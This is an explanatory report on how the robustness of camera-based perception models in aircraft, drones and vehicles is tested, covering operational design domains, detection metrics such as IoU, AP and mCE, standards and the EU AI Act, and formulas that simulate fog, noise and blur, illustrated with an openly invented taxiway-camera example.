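# Open testing tools for the robustness of image-based perception in safety-critical systems

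## How a camera-based perception model is tested

A perception model is a neural network that turns camera images into information a machine acts on, such as a label, a box around an object or a steering command. Cars, drones, robots and experimental aircraft use such models. Their output can get worse in fog, in low sun or when the lens is dirty, and engineers try to measure how much worse before the machine goes into service. They usually alter labeled images in a controlled way and count the extra mistakes. Free, open-source software is available for this work. Passing such a test shows that the model reached a certain score on a particular set of images. Concluding that the whole machine is safe in a particular place requires several further assumptions that the score does not establish.

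### What goes in and what comes out

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image. Its output depends on the task.

Classification gives the whole image one label. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines an Airbus prototype that classifies grey crops from video filmed on taxiing aircraft, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each crop gets one of four labels: aircraft, vehicle, person, or "negative" if there is no object.

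An object detector has to locate objects as well as classify them. It outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers set a confidence threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.7 for a detector that finds runways during landing.

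Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it suits painted lines and other things that fit badly into a rectangle. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) applies it to airport surface markings to locate a taxiing aircraft.

A steering model outputs a command instead of a description of the image. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a tiny one for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Once a second, the model receives an image shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels and returns a rudder command. A command can be off by half a degree or by twenty, whereas a label is either right or wrong.

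### Why reading the code does not help

Engineers who write ordinary aircraft software follow the DO-178C guidance. They trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, the tests of that code and the test results, and they check that all the code serves a requirement. As Durand and colleagues explain, a neural network offers nothing comparable to trace. Its behaviour depends on parameters, often millions of them, that training has adjusted to fit example images. No single parameter represents "report a vehicle at 100 metres", and different subsets of parameters affect the output for different images. Someone could read the whole program and still not know whether the network will recognise a fire truck in drizzle as a vehicle.

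The evidence therefore has to come from the model's behaviour. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai et al., 2024) divides the methods into testing, which runs the model on altered inputs and checks its answers, and verification, which tries to establish that the model's answers stay correct across a given range of alterations. Both require someone to specify first the conditions under which the model must work and what counts as a right answer.

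### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions a system is designed for. The term comes from driving automation. The British standards body's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the vehicle engineers' standard SAE J3016 and names environment, geography and time of day among the possible limits. ISO (2023), the international standards organisation, has a separate standard for describing an ODD for automated road vehicles. Aviation engineers have adopted the idea, and Durand and colleagues want the ODD to include the proportion of a system's operation that its makers expect in each condition.

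In an invented system called the taxiway camera, a camera in an airliner's nose feeds a detector that draws boxes around vehicles on the taxiway ahead. A box in the aircraft's path triggers an alert for the pilots. The makers limit the system to 20 named airports, daylight and visibility of at least 800 metres. They expect 80% of taxiing to be in dry weather, 15% in rain and 5% in mist or thin fog. If they assemble 10,000 test images in those proportions, 500 will show mist or thin fog.

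On March 22, 2026, a jet landing at LaGuardia in New York struck a fire truck on the runway, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). Both pilots died. AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* reports that the airport's surveillance system gave no alert because the rescue vehicles had no transponders. A camera doesn't need vehicles to carry transponders, but the makers of the taxiway camera exclude both night and runway use from its domain. The collision happened on a runway at 23:37, so even a perfect test score within that domain would have no bearing on it.

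According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance on autonomous vehicles, developers who have written down a vehicle's operating conditions must demonstrate that it operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough may have to narrow those conditions. For example, Durand and colleagues estimated their runway detector's probability of failure at 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the target of 10⁻⁴. One remedy they propose is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

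### The test oracle

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output is right or wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) divides an oracle into the facts used to judge the output and the procedure for judging it. For the taxiway camera, the facts are boxes that a human annotator drew around each vehicle, and the procedure compares the model's boxes with them.

Testers compare the model's box with the annotator's using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the model's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels further right. They share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This counts as a correct detection at the usual threshold of 0.5 but as an error at 0.75.

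Oracles are hard to obtain. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) ranks automating them among the most significant challenges in software testing, and *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes cases in which checking a result is extremely difficult or impossible. A new photograph of a taxiway, for example, has no correct answer to test against until someone draws boxes around the objects in it. Image alteration reduces this work because testers can annotate the clear picture once and reuse its boxes on every altered copy. Adding fog to a picture, for instance, does not change where a truck appears in it.

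### From counts to scores

Accuracy is the fraction of labels that the model gets right. Elboher and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.3% for the Airbus prototype, which labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) also measures accuracy on perturbed images, which are images changed in a controlled way for the test. Accuracy can overstate how well a model performs. If 95 of 100 crops contain no vehicle, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every vehicle.

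Evaluating a detector requires both precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of vehicles it finds. Suppose the test images for the taxiway camera contain 100 vehicles, and the detector draws 90 boxes, of which 80 match a vehicle. Precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. The pilots would get ten false boxes and no box for twenty vehicles. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more vehicles but usually draws more false boxes.

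Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, set out the procedure: vary the confidence threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. With four vehicles and five boxes, of which the third and fifth are wrong, the points are these:

| Boxes kept, most confident first | Correct | Precision | Recall |
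|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) sets the precision at each recall to the highest precision achieved at that recall or above. This gives a precision of 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. Beyond that, precision is zero because the detector never finds the fourth vehicle. The area under this precision-recall curve is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

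Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. With two classes, an AP of 0.69 for vehicles and 0.51 for people would give an mAP of 0.60. Researchers often also average over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and write the result as mAP@0.5:0.95. The shifted box from the IoU example would pass at only four of the ten thresholds, so this stricter score drops when boxes fit poorly as well as when they are missing.

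### One test from start to finish

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) measured how fog affects a ground-based drone detector of the kind an airport might use against intruding drones.

The test began with a set of images and a condition. The images came from Anti-UAV300, a collection of 318 drone videos, all filmed in clear air, with 280,067 hand-drawn boxes in the colour footage. The 91 videos used for testing were separate from the training material. This matters because neighbouring frames look almost alike, so a model could score well on a test frame by having memorised a nearly identical one in training.

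Next they altered the test images with a formula that imitates the scattering of light in fog. One number, β, sets the density, and they stepped it from 0.05 to 0.14 to get ten severity levels. The original boxes served as the right answers throughout. They then ran two versions of the same detector, YOLOv5m, at every level. One had trained on clear images only, the other on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. They trained each version three times from different random seeds, to see how much of any difference was luck. The last step was to plot the score against severity. Some of the points, in mAP@0.5:0.95:

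| Fog density β | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The full curve shows where the detector stops being usable, which a tester who compared only "clear" with "foggy" would have misjudged. About a third of the clear-trained detector's total performance loss occurs in the lightest fog, and roughly 70% by the third level. Recall fell from 0.919 in clear air to 0.382 at the third level, while the remaining boxes kept a mean IoU of about 0.75, so the detector missed most of the drones but still placed its boxes well on those it found. Training on fog improved results at every fog level, but it lowered the clear-air score by 0.052 and did not prevent the collapse in the thickest fog.

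A detector will probably perform worse as image corruption gets more severe. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) plots the performance of four other detectors on a standard photograph collection, and all of them decline steadily as severity increases. Testing is the only way to find the severity at which a particular model's performance drops fastest.

### What "open" means, and who builds the tools

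In this report, a tool is open if its source code is public and its licence lets other people reuse it. The usual standard is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006). It requires licences to let anyone redistribute the software and build modified versions, and forbids them from excluding any field of use. A free-of-charge program that bars commercial or military use therefore does not qualify. Public source code lets safety engineers see exactly how a tool simulates conditions such as fog.

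Universities build most of these tools. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 with approved open-source licences. At least 20 came from academic groups, one came from an individual, and companies built the rest. Most of the 28 deal only with deliberate attacks on a model, and several are for text, so fewer can test how a model handles fog or lens faults. Public programmes also fund some of the work. For example, the US government's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which lets test engineers simulate changes in cameras and their surroundings.

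### The step from a test result to a safety claim

Suppose the taxiway camera's detector scores well on a fog test, and its makers conclude that the system is safe enough at their 20 airports. The score supports that conclusion only if five premises are all true.

1. The measure captures what safety needs. Recall treats all vehicles alike, so a missed tug 30 metres ahead of the nose costs the detector exactly as much as a missed van on a distant service road.

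2. The altered images stand for real conditions. Levy Birkental and colleagues made their fog thickest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones were, and they say plainly that this does not reproduce true distance. When they spread the fog evenly at the same ten values of β, the clear-trained detector scored 0.492 in the lightest fog instead of 0.373.

3. The tests cover the operating conditions. The drone test has no level between clear air and β = 0.05, which is where the steepest single drop occurs. It also has no rain, and no dirty lens.

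4. Model errors track system failures. In the landing system that Durand and colleagues describe, a tracker, a health monitor and comparisons with other navigation aids all stand between the runway detector and the controls, so many of its errors would do no harm. Errors that persist over many frames might get through, and a frame-by-frame score does not separate them from scattered ones. Wang and colleagues find that most robustness assessment stays at the level of the model.

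5. The tool and its results can be trusted for the deployed model. Converting a network to run on an aircraft's computer can change it slightly, for instance by rounding its parameters, so the model in the test and the model in the air may differ. The tool may have faults of its own. Only five of the 28 that Owotogbe and colleagues examined had received a code change in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. The others may still work perfectly well, but whoever relies on one has to check.

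## What counts as robust, and how it is measured

A fog score for the taxiway camera supports a safety claim only if it measures a property that safety depends on. This is hard to check because engineers use the word "robust" for at least five properties, and a detector can have one without the others. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) propose two questions about any claim of robustness: which aspect of performance must hold steady ("robustness of what"), and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what").

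### Five properties that share the word

Natural robustness is how well a model performs when conditions change without an attack. The fog test in the previous section measures this. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call it corruption robustness. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) divides it further into distribution shift, such as a change from sunny days to rainy ones, and noise and distortion, such as blur from a damaged sensor, though a raindrop on the lens would fit either category.

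Adversarial robustness concerns images deliberately altered to make the model err. The attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage while staying too small for a person to notice. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria and its research partners, mentions 8/255 as a typical size limit. This usually means that no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

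Local robustness describes a model's behaviour around one particular image. In the definition that Wang and colleagues give, a model F is δ-locally robust at an image x if, for every image x′,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ  ⟹  F(x′) = F(x)

The double bars stand for a distance between two images, often the largest change in any single pixel. The formula means that every image within distance δ of x gets the same label as x. Engineers can also define the neighbourhood by something other than pixel values. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards on neural network robustness (ISO/IEC, 2023) gives the example of a car that the model must still label as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. For some networks, engineers can prove local robustness mathematically, but each proof covers only one image and its neighbourhood. Fog usually falls outside a neighbourhood of 8 steps per pixel. For example,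 if fog lightens a black tyre from a pixel value of 30 to 120, the change is 90 steps.

Generalization is performance on new, unaltered images from the kind of source the model trained on. The makers of the taxiway camera would test it with new footage from the same 20 airports. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a study in which leading image classifiers did worse on new test images than on the original ones, even though the collectors had followed the same procedure. Good generalization doesn't guarantee the other properties. Scher and Trügler (2022) point out in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* that a model can generalize well while many of its individual answers would change under a small disturbance.

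Output stability means that the answer stays the same when the image changes slightly, whether or not the answer is right. For a steering model, testers would instead require the command to stay within some limit, such as two degrees of its original value. Testers can measure stability on unlabelled footage because they only compare one output with another.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast natural robustness, as an average, with adversarial robustness, as a worst case. For the average, a tester draws images and corruptions roughly as often as they occur in the world and records how often the model f gives the right label y:

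average-case robustness = E[ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

where c is a corruption and E is the mean over all corruptions. For the worst case, the tester counts an image as a success only if the model gets it right under every allowed perturbation.

Average-case and worst-case scores can differ enormously. For example, suppose a test lays 100 different fog patterns over each of 1,000 images. If the model fails on three patterns for every image, its average-case score is 97% and its worst-case score is zero. If it fails on all 100 patterns for 30 of the images and on none for the rest, both scores are 97%.

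Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, argue that the worst case is the wrong basis for general risk assessment. A very damaging perturbation that never occurs in practice calls for less action than a milder one that occurs every week. They define risk as the average loss, with each perturbation weighted by its likelihood and each error by the damage it does. In practice they estimate the risk separately for each condition and add the results in proportion. For the taxiway camera, which does 80% of its taxiing in dry weather, 15% in rain and 5% in mist, miss rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 would give

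0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.075

Mist accounts for 0.020 of that total, so more than a quarter of the misses would come from a twentieth of the taxiing.

Scher and Trügler reach a similar view by looking at individual predictions. A common measure of adversarial robustness is the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. That distance doesn't show how likely a natural disturbance is to change the input in that way. One image might be misclassified after a tiny change that would almost never occur naturally, while another might need a larger change that ordinary haze could easily cause. Scher and Trügler therefore propose estimating the probability that a realistic disturbance changes the prediction. Their method uses random sampling and only works for inputs made up of few numbers, so it can't yet be applied to camera images.

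Averages rarely reveal rare failures. The target that Durand and colleagues set for their runway detector allows one failure in 10,000 approaches. A random sample of 10,000 approaches could easily contain no failures, even if the system only just meets the target. A deliberate search for bad cases may find a failure much sooner but won't show how often it would occur, so a safety argument probably needs both random sampling and deliberate search.

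### From a curve to a single number

People choosing between models usually want a shorter summary than a full curve of performance against severity, and the simplest is the drop in score. The absolute drop is the clean score minus the perturbed score, and the relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the clean score. In the drone test, the lightest fog lowered the score of the detector trained only on clear images by 0.194 from 0.567, a relative drop of 34%. The score of the detector also trained on fog fell by 0.019 from 0.515, a relative drop of 4%.

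Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a summary that many later researchers adopted, the mean corruption error (mCE). They applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to a standard set of photographs called ImageNet. Each type came in five severity levels, and they named the resulting collection ImageNet-C. Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To put them on one scale, they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

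CE(c) = [ E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c) ] ÷ [ A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c) ]

E(s,c) is the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. The mCE is the mean of the 15 values. The relative mCE first subtracts each network's clean error from every term, so it compares how much corruption raises the two networks' error rates.

| Network | Clean error, % | mCE, % | Relative mCE, % |
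|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more between clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of ResNet-50's apparent gain in robustness was a gain in accuracy. DenseNet-121 is a little worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on both of the other measures. These networks are old now, but any set of models can rank differently from one column to another.

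For stability, Hendrycks and Dietterich measured the probability that a prediction flips. They built short sequences in which a photograph slides, tilts, brightens or grows by a tiny amount from frame to frame, and counted the changes of label. With m sequences of n frames each,

flip probability = (number of neighbouring pairs of frames with different labels) ÷ ( m × (n − 1) )

Noisy frames have no natural order, so each was compared with the clean frame. The network ResNet-18 changed its label in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames when the picture was only growing or shrinking slightly. A vehicle ahead of a taxiing aircraft grows in the picture in much the same way.

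A model with fewer flips can make more errors. In ten consecutive frames that all contain a truck, one model detects the truck in every frame except the third, seventh and eighth. It makes three errors and flips in four of the nine transitions between frames, so its flip probability is 4/9. Another model detects the truck in the first five frames and misses it in the last five. Its flip probability is only 1/9, but it makes five errors.

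For the last measure, testers set a minimum score, raise the severity and record the highest level at which the model still meets that score. If the severity scale corresponds to real conditions, the result is in terms an operator can use, such as "down to 800 metres' visibility". Someone also has to justify the minimum score. The draft of Part 3 of the standards series (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires developers to set such thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing.

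### Two detectors that change places

The makers of the taxiway camera have two candidate detectors, A and B, and an older one as the baseline. They measure recall in clear air and at five fog levels. Level 3 corresponds to a visibility of 800 metres, the limit of the system's operational design domain. All the numbers are invented.

| Fog level | A | B | Older detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
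| 1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

A's corruption error is the sum of its miss rates in fog, 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.30 + 0.38 = 1.06, divided by the older detector's total of 2.50, which gives 42%. The relative version first subtracts five times each detector's clear-air miss rate from its total, which gives (1.06 − 0.20) ÷ (2.50 − 1.00) = 57%.

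| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall in fog | 0.79 | 0.75 | A |
| Absolute drop from clear air | 0.17 | 0.11 | B |
| Relative drop | 18% | 13% | B |
| Corruption error | 42% | 51% | A |
| Relative corruption error | 57% | 38% | B |
| Highest level with recall of at least 0.80 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Highest level with recall of at least 0.60 | 5 | 4 | A |

B does better in every comparison based on a drop in score, mainly because it starts ten points lower than A. It also does better at a threshold of 0.80, and this advantage matters because B finds more vehicles at 800 metres' visibility. At a threshold of 0.60, A does better, but only because of its results at fog levels in which the system is not supposed to operate.

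Most taxiing takes place without mist, and in those conditions A misses 4 vehicles in 100 while B misses 14. The makers would do better to choose A and restrict it to the visibility of level 2 than to choose B for its smaller drop. They need more than one row of the table to reach that decision.

### Where the measures mislead

A detector that never draws a box is perfectly stable. Its flip probability is zero, its recall doesn't drop in fog, and it satisfies the formula for local robustness at every image for any δ. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Leino and colleagues that only a degenerate model can be locally robust at every image. A model that uses two labels must have a boundary between them, and some images will lie arbitrarily close to it. Leino and colleagues propose adding a refusal to the model's possible answers, for images near the boundary. The taxiway camera could show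 the pilots a "vehicle detection unavailable" light in such cases, though the light would not be useful if it were always on.

A weak model poses a milder form of the same problem. A detector with a recall of 0.30 in clear air cannot lose more than 0.30, however thick the fog. One method in the ISO/IEC draft counts a system as robust along a given property if its performance drops by less than a chosen threshold, so a blind detector would pass. The draft also requires developers to measure performance as a separate quality, so nobody following all of it would approve such a detector. Still, a safety argument should never cite a drop without the score it started from. Schweighofer and colleagues address this in their audits by requiring a minimum performance that depends on the risk.

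Averaging over objects can also hide a failure that affects only some of them. Say the test images show 900 nearby vehicles and 100 distant ones that are only a few pixels high. In clear air the detector finds 882 of the nearby vehicles and 80 of the distant ones, for a recall of 0.962. In fog it still finds 882 nearby vehicles but only 30 distant ones, for a recall of 0.912. Overall recall falls by only 0.05, although the detector misses more than half of the distant vehicles it found in clear air. Detecting distant vehicles gives the crew time to react. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle 300 metres away is half a minute away.

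The obvious remedy is to report results separately for each part of the domain. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to evaluate each part against its own threshold, and Part 2 of the series gives the example of a domain limited to faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels. But separate results don't show how serious each miss is. Schwerdtner and colleagues give the example of a car's segmentation model missing a pedestrian. The error is worse if the model has marked the ground under the pedestrian as drivable, but a count of wrong pixels doesn't reflect that difference.

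Averages over types of corruption need the same care. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% includes corruption errors of 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur. A newer benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), also reports a mean over the same 15 corruptions. The choice of corruptions also determines how much each kind counts toward the mean. Three of the 15 are kinds of pixel noise, and for each of the seven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich compare in detail, the three noise scores are within six points of each other. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping when models that resist one tend to resist the other, and warns that a benchmark with many overlapping corruptions gives them too much weight. With a fifth of its weight on noise, the 15-corruption mean is of little use to an airport operator concerned about mist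 and low sun.

### Whether robustness to one change predicts robustness to another

Testers could use fewer conditions if robustness to one reliably carried over to others, and the broadest evidence on this is fairly encouraging. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100,000 models, using 26 training methods on eight datasets. They found that a model that improved on one kind of shift tended to improve on others, but that two shifts at once usually hurt more than one, with some exceptions. A detector that copes with rain and low sun separately may therefore fail when low sun shines on a wet taxiway. The ISO/IEC draft accordingly requires tests of meaningful combinations.

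Smaller studies have found exceptions to the tendency seen across thousands of models. Hendrycks and Dietterich report earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other blurs. In their own tests, adding batch normalization, a common training technique, made a network more robust to corruption but less stable from frame to frame. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) ranks several versions of an image classifier by their performance on naturally different photographs, and the ranking does not hold on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C. That comparison rests on one training run for each of two versions, so the result could be due to chance. If it isn't, a detector's score in simulated fog may be a poor guide to its performance in real fog.

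The link between adversarial and natural robustness is even less dependable. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already shown to fail against attackers. It still cut the flip probability under ordinary small changes by 41% in relative terms. A defence that does stop attackers might not improve stability at all. Good results in fog suggest that the taxiway camera may also do well in rain, but its makers still have to test it in rain.

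### Definitions in the standards and the EU AI Act

The ISO/IEC draft repeats the standards' usual definition of a robust system as one that performs as well as it normally does "under any circumstances". Nobody could test that literally, since no ordinary camera works in complete darkness. To make the definition testable, the draft requires developers to document the intended domain, the atypical conditions they have in mind and, where the method needs it, the behaviour they expect. It also distinguishes robustness inside the domain from robustness outside it. For the taxiway camera, a test in thin fog is inside the domain and a test at night is outside it.

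Auditors don't all distinguish robustness from ordinary performance in the same way, so two certificates could use the word "robustness" for different sets of tests. Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as keeping a certain level of performance under deviations from the application domain. By that definition, the thin-fog test measures ordinary performance, and only the night test measures robustness.

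The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not define robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Commission's summary mentions errors, faults and inconsistencies in one sentence and places adversarial examples under cybersecurity in another. This roughly matches the division between natural and adversarial robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets both requirements as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance, and finds legal shortcomings in how the Act sets them out.

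Tamponi and colleagues object that the Act provides no parameters, metrics or acceptable limits. They also quote its requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. That wording is hard to reconcile with "an appropriate level", because a developer can reach an appropriate level and stop, whereas almost any system could be made a little more resilient. Neither phrase would help anyone choose between detectors A and B.

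The Act has a reason not to set a single number for robustness, since it covers everything from medical devices to software that screens job applicants, and no one number could suit them all. Tamponi and colleagues agree, and give two medical image classifiers as examples. Researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, and tested a tuberculosis classifier by training it on Chinese chest X-rays and trying it on American ones. Both tests concerned robustness, but neither could have replaced the other. *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage, and the Act relies on technical standards for the detail. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that general standards would be detailed enough, and proposed separate ones for each field of use. The ISO/IEC draft partly supports their view, since it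 tells developers to choose and justify a metric and a threshold but gives no values.

The makers of the taxiway camera would therefore have to write their own requirement. To make failure clear, they might require a recall of at least 0.90 in clear air and at least 0.80 at every fog level down to 800 metres' visibility. The same minimums would apply to distant vehicles counted separately. Detector A fails this requirement at fog level 3, and detector B fails it in clear air.

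## Altering images to imitate weather, lighting and camera faults

To check a requirement such as a recall of 0.80 at 800 metres' visibility, the makers of the taxiway camera need pictures of vehicles in fog. Real ones are scarce, and the makers can't control the thickness of fog at 20 airports, so they use software to alter labelled pictures taken on clear days. Some tools apply arithmetic to the pixel values without accounting for the camera, while others calculate how the air, lens and sensor affect the light that forms the image.

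### What happens to the pixels

Most of the available alterations belong to one of seven families.

| Family | What it imitates | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low light, sensor faults | Adds a random amount to each pixel, or turns some pixels black or white |
| Blur | Poor focus, a moving camera | Replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours |
| Weather | Fog, mist, light snow | Mixes each pixel with the colour of the sky |
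| Lens distortion | Wide-angle lenses | Moves pixels towards or away from the centre |
| Geometry | A tilted, shifted or closer camera | Rotates, shifts, crops or rescales the picture |
| Occlusion | Raindrops or dirt on the lens | Covers or smears patches of the picture |
| Colour and light | Low sun, under- or overexposure | Rescales brightness, contrast or colour |

For Gaussian noise, the software draws a random number n for each pixel from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. It adds n to the pixel's value x and cuts the result off at 0 and 255:

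x′ = min(255, max(0, x + n))

Noise with σ = 20 might add 14, −35 and 6 to three pixels of a black tyre that each have a value of 30, changing them to 44, 0 and 36, since values below 0 are clipped. Raising σ makes the noise more severe. Real sensor noise depends on the light. Light releases electrons in each pixel of the sensor, and a count of N electrons varies by roughly √N between exposures. A bright pixel with 10,000 electrons therefore varies by about 1%, and a dark one with 100 electrons by about 10%.

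Sensors also develop faults that normally distributed noise doesn't imitate. Davidson (2024), in *A comparative analysis of optical sensor*, simulated dead pixels and wrongly scaled pixel values in overhead images. The detector RT-DETR was more robust to both faults than YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, particularly on large objects such as tankers.

Motion blur is an average along the direction of movement. If the camera moves sideways by five pixels during the exposure, each new pixel is the mean of five old ones in the same row:

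x′ᵢ = (xᵢ₋₂ + xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₂) ÷ 5

Blurring turns a sharp edge between a dark area with a brightness of 30 and a bright one at 220 into a ramp of 30, 68, 106, 144, 182, 220. This changes a large truck little because only its edges are affected. A distant person two pixels wide, at 220 against a background of 30, becomes a smear six pixels wide that peaks at 106.

Fog does two things to a pixel. It blocks part of the light from the object and adds light of its own:

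x′ = t·x + (1 − t)·A, where t = e^(−βd)

Here A is the brightness of the fog, β its density, d the distance to the object and t the share of the object's light that gets through. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which t has dropped to 0.05, so a visibility of 800 metres corresponds to a β of about 0.0037 per metre. For an object 200 metres away, t is then 0.47. If A is 200, the brightness of a black tyre at that distance rises from 30 to 120, and that of a white panel beside it drops from 220 to 209. The difference between them shrinks from 190 to 90, and at 400 metres it would be about 42.

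The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain. Testers can estimate the distances, measure them with another sensor, or use a single distance for the whole picture. Using a single distance is easiest, but it makes the fog equally thick in front of a tug 30 metres away and a van 300 metres away. In real fog with a visibility of 800 metres, 89% of the light from the tug would reach the camera, compared with 33% of the light from the van.

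Brightness changes are simpler. checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial* uses the example of a factor of 0.5, which halves the image's brightness. A factor of 2 pushes every pixel value above 127 to the maximum and removes the detail in bright areas, much as overexposure does. Halving the brightness imitates underexposure less well, because a photograph taken in half the light would also be noisier.

Geometric changes and lens distortion move objects, so the software has to move the annotator's boxes too, and the new boxes can be too large. For example, if an oval object fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a tool rotates the image by 10 degrees, the rotated oval needs a box of 99 by 52 pixels. A tool that rotates the corners of the original box and draws a new upright box around them produces one of 107 by 67. If that box is treated as the correct answer, a detector that boxed the oval perfectly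 would have an IoU of only 0.72 and would fail at a threshold of 0.75.

### Libraries written for training

Programmers wrote many of these alterations for training models rather than testing them. Augmentation libraries make altered copies of training images so that a model learns from more varied material. Albumentations, an open-source example, includes blur, noise, artificial rain, sun flare and many other effects, all of which testers can use for free.

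These libraries usually pick a new strength for each image at random from a range, because randomness helps in training. But a tester has to fix and record the strength to plot performance against severity.

A model may also have been trained on the same alteration that the test uses. The drone detector was trained and tested on the same artificial fog, so some of its gain may come from learning that fog formula. Such training can probably help in real conditions too, since *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that training on perturbed data made driving models more robust to real glare, raindrops and occlusions. Testers should still ask which alterations the developers used in training, and include others in the test.

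### One frame or a whole video

All the formulas above alter a single image. A camera on a moving aircraft produces a stream of images, and the software that processes the detector's output often combines several frames before it raises an alert. The test result then depends on how the alteration changes from one frame to the next.

Some effects, such as the noise from counting electrons, should change at random from one image to the next, but a dead pixel should stay in the same place. Fog should keep its density while the distances in the formula shrink as the aircraft approaches, and motion blur should follow the camera's direction of motion.

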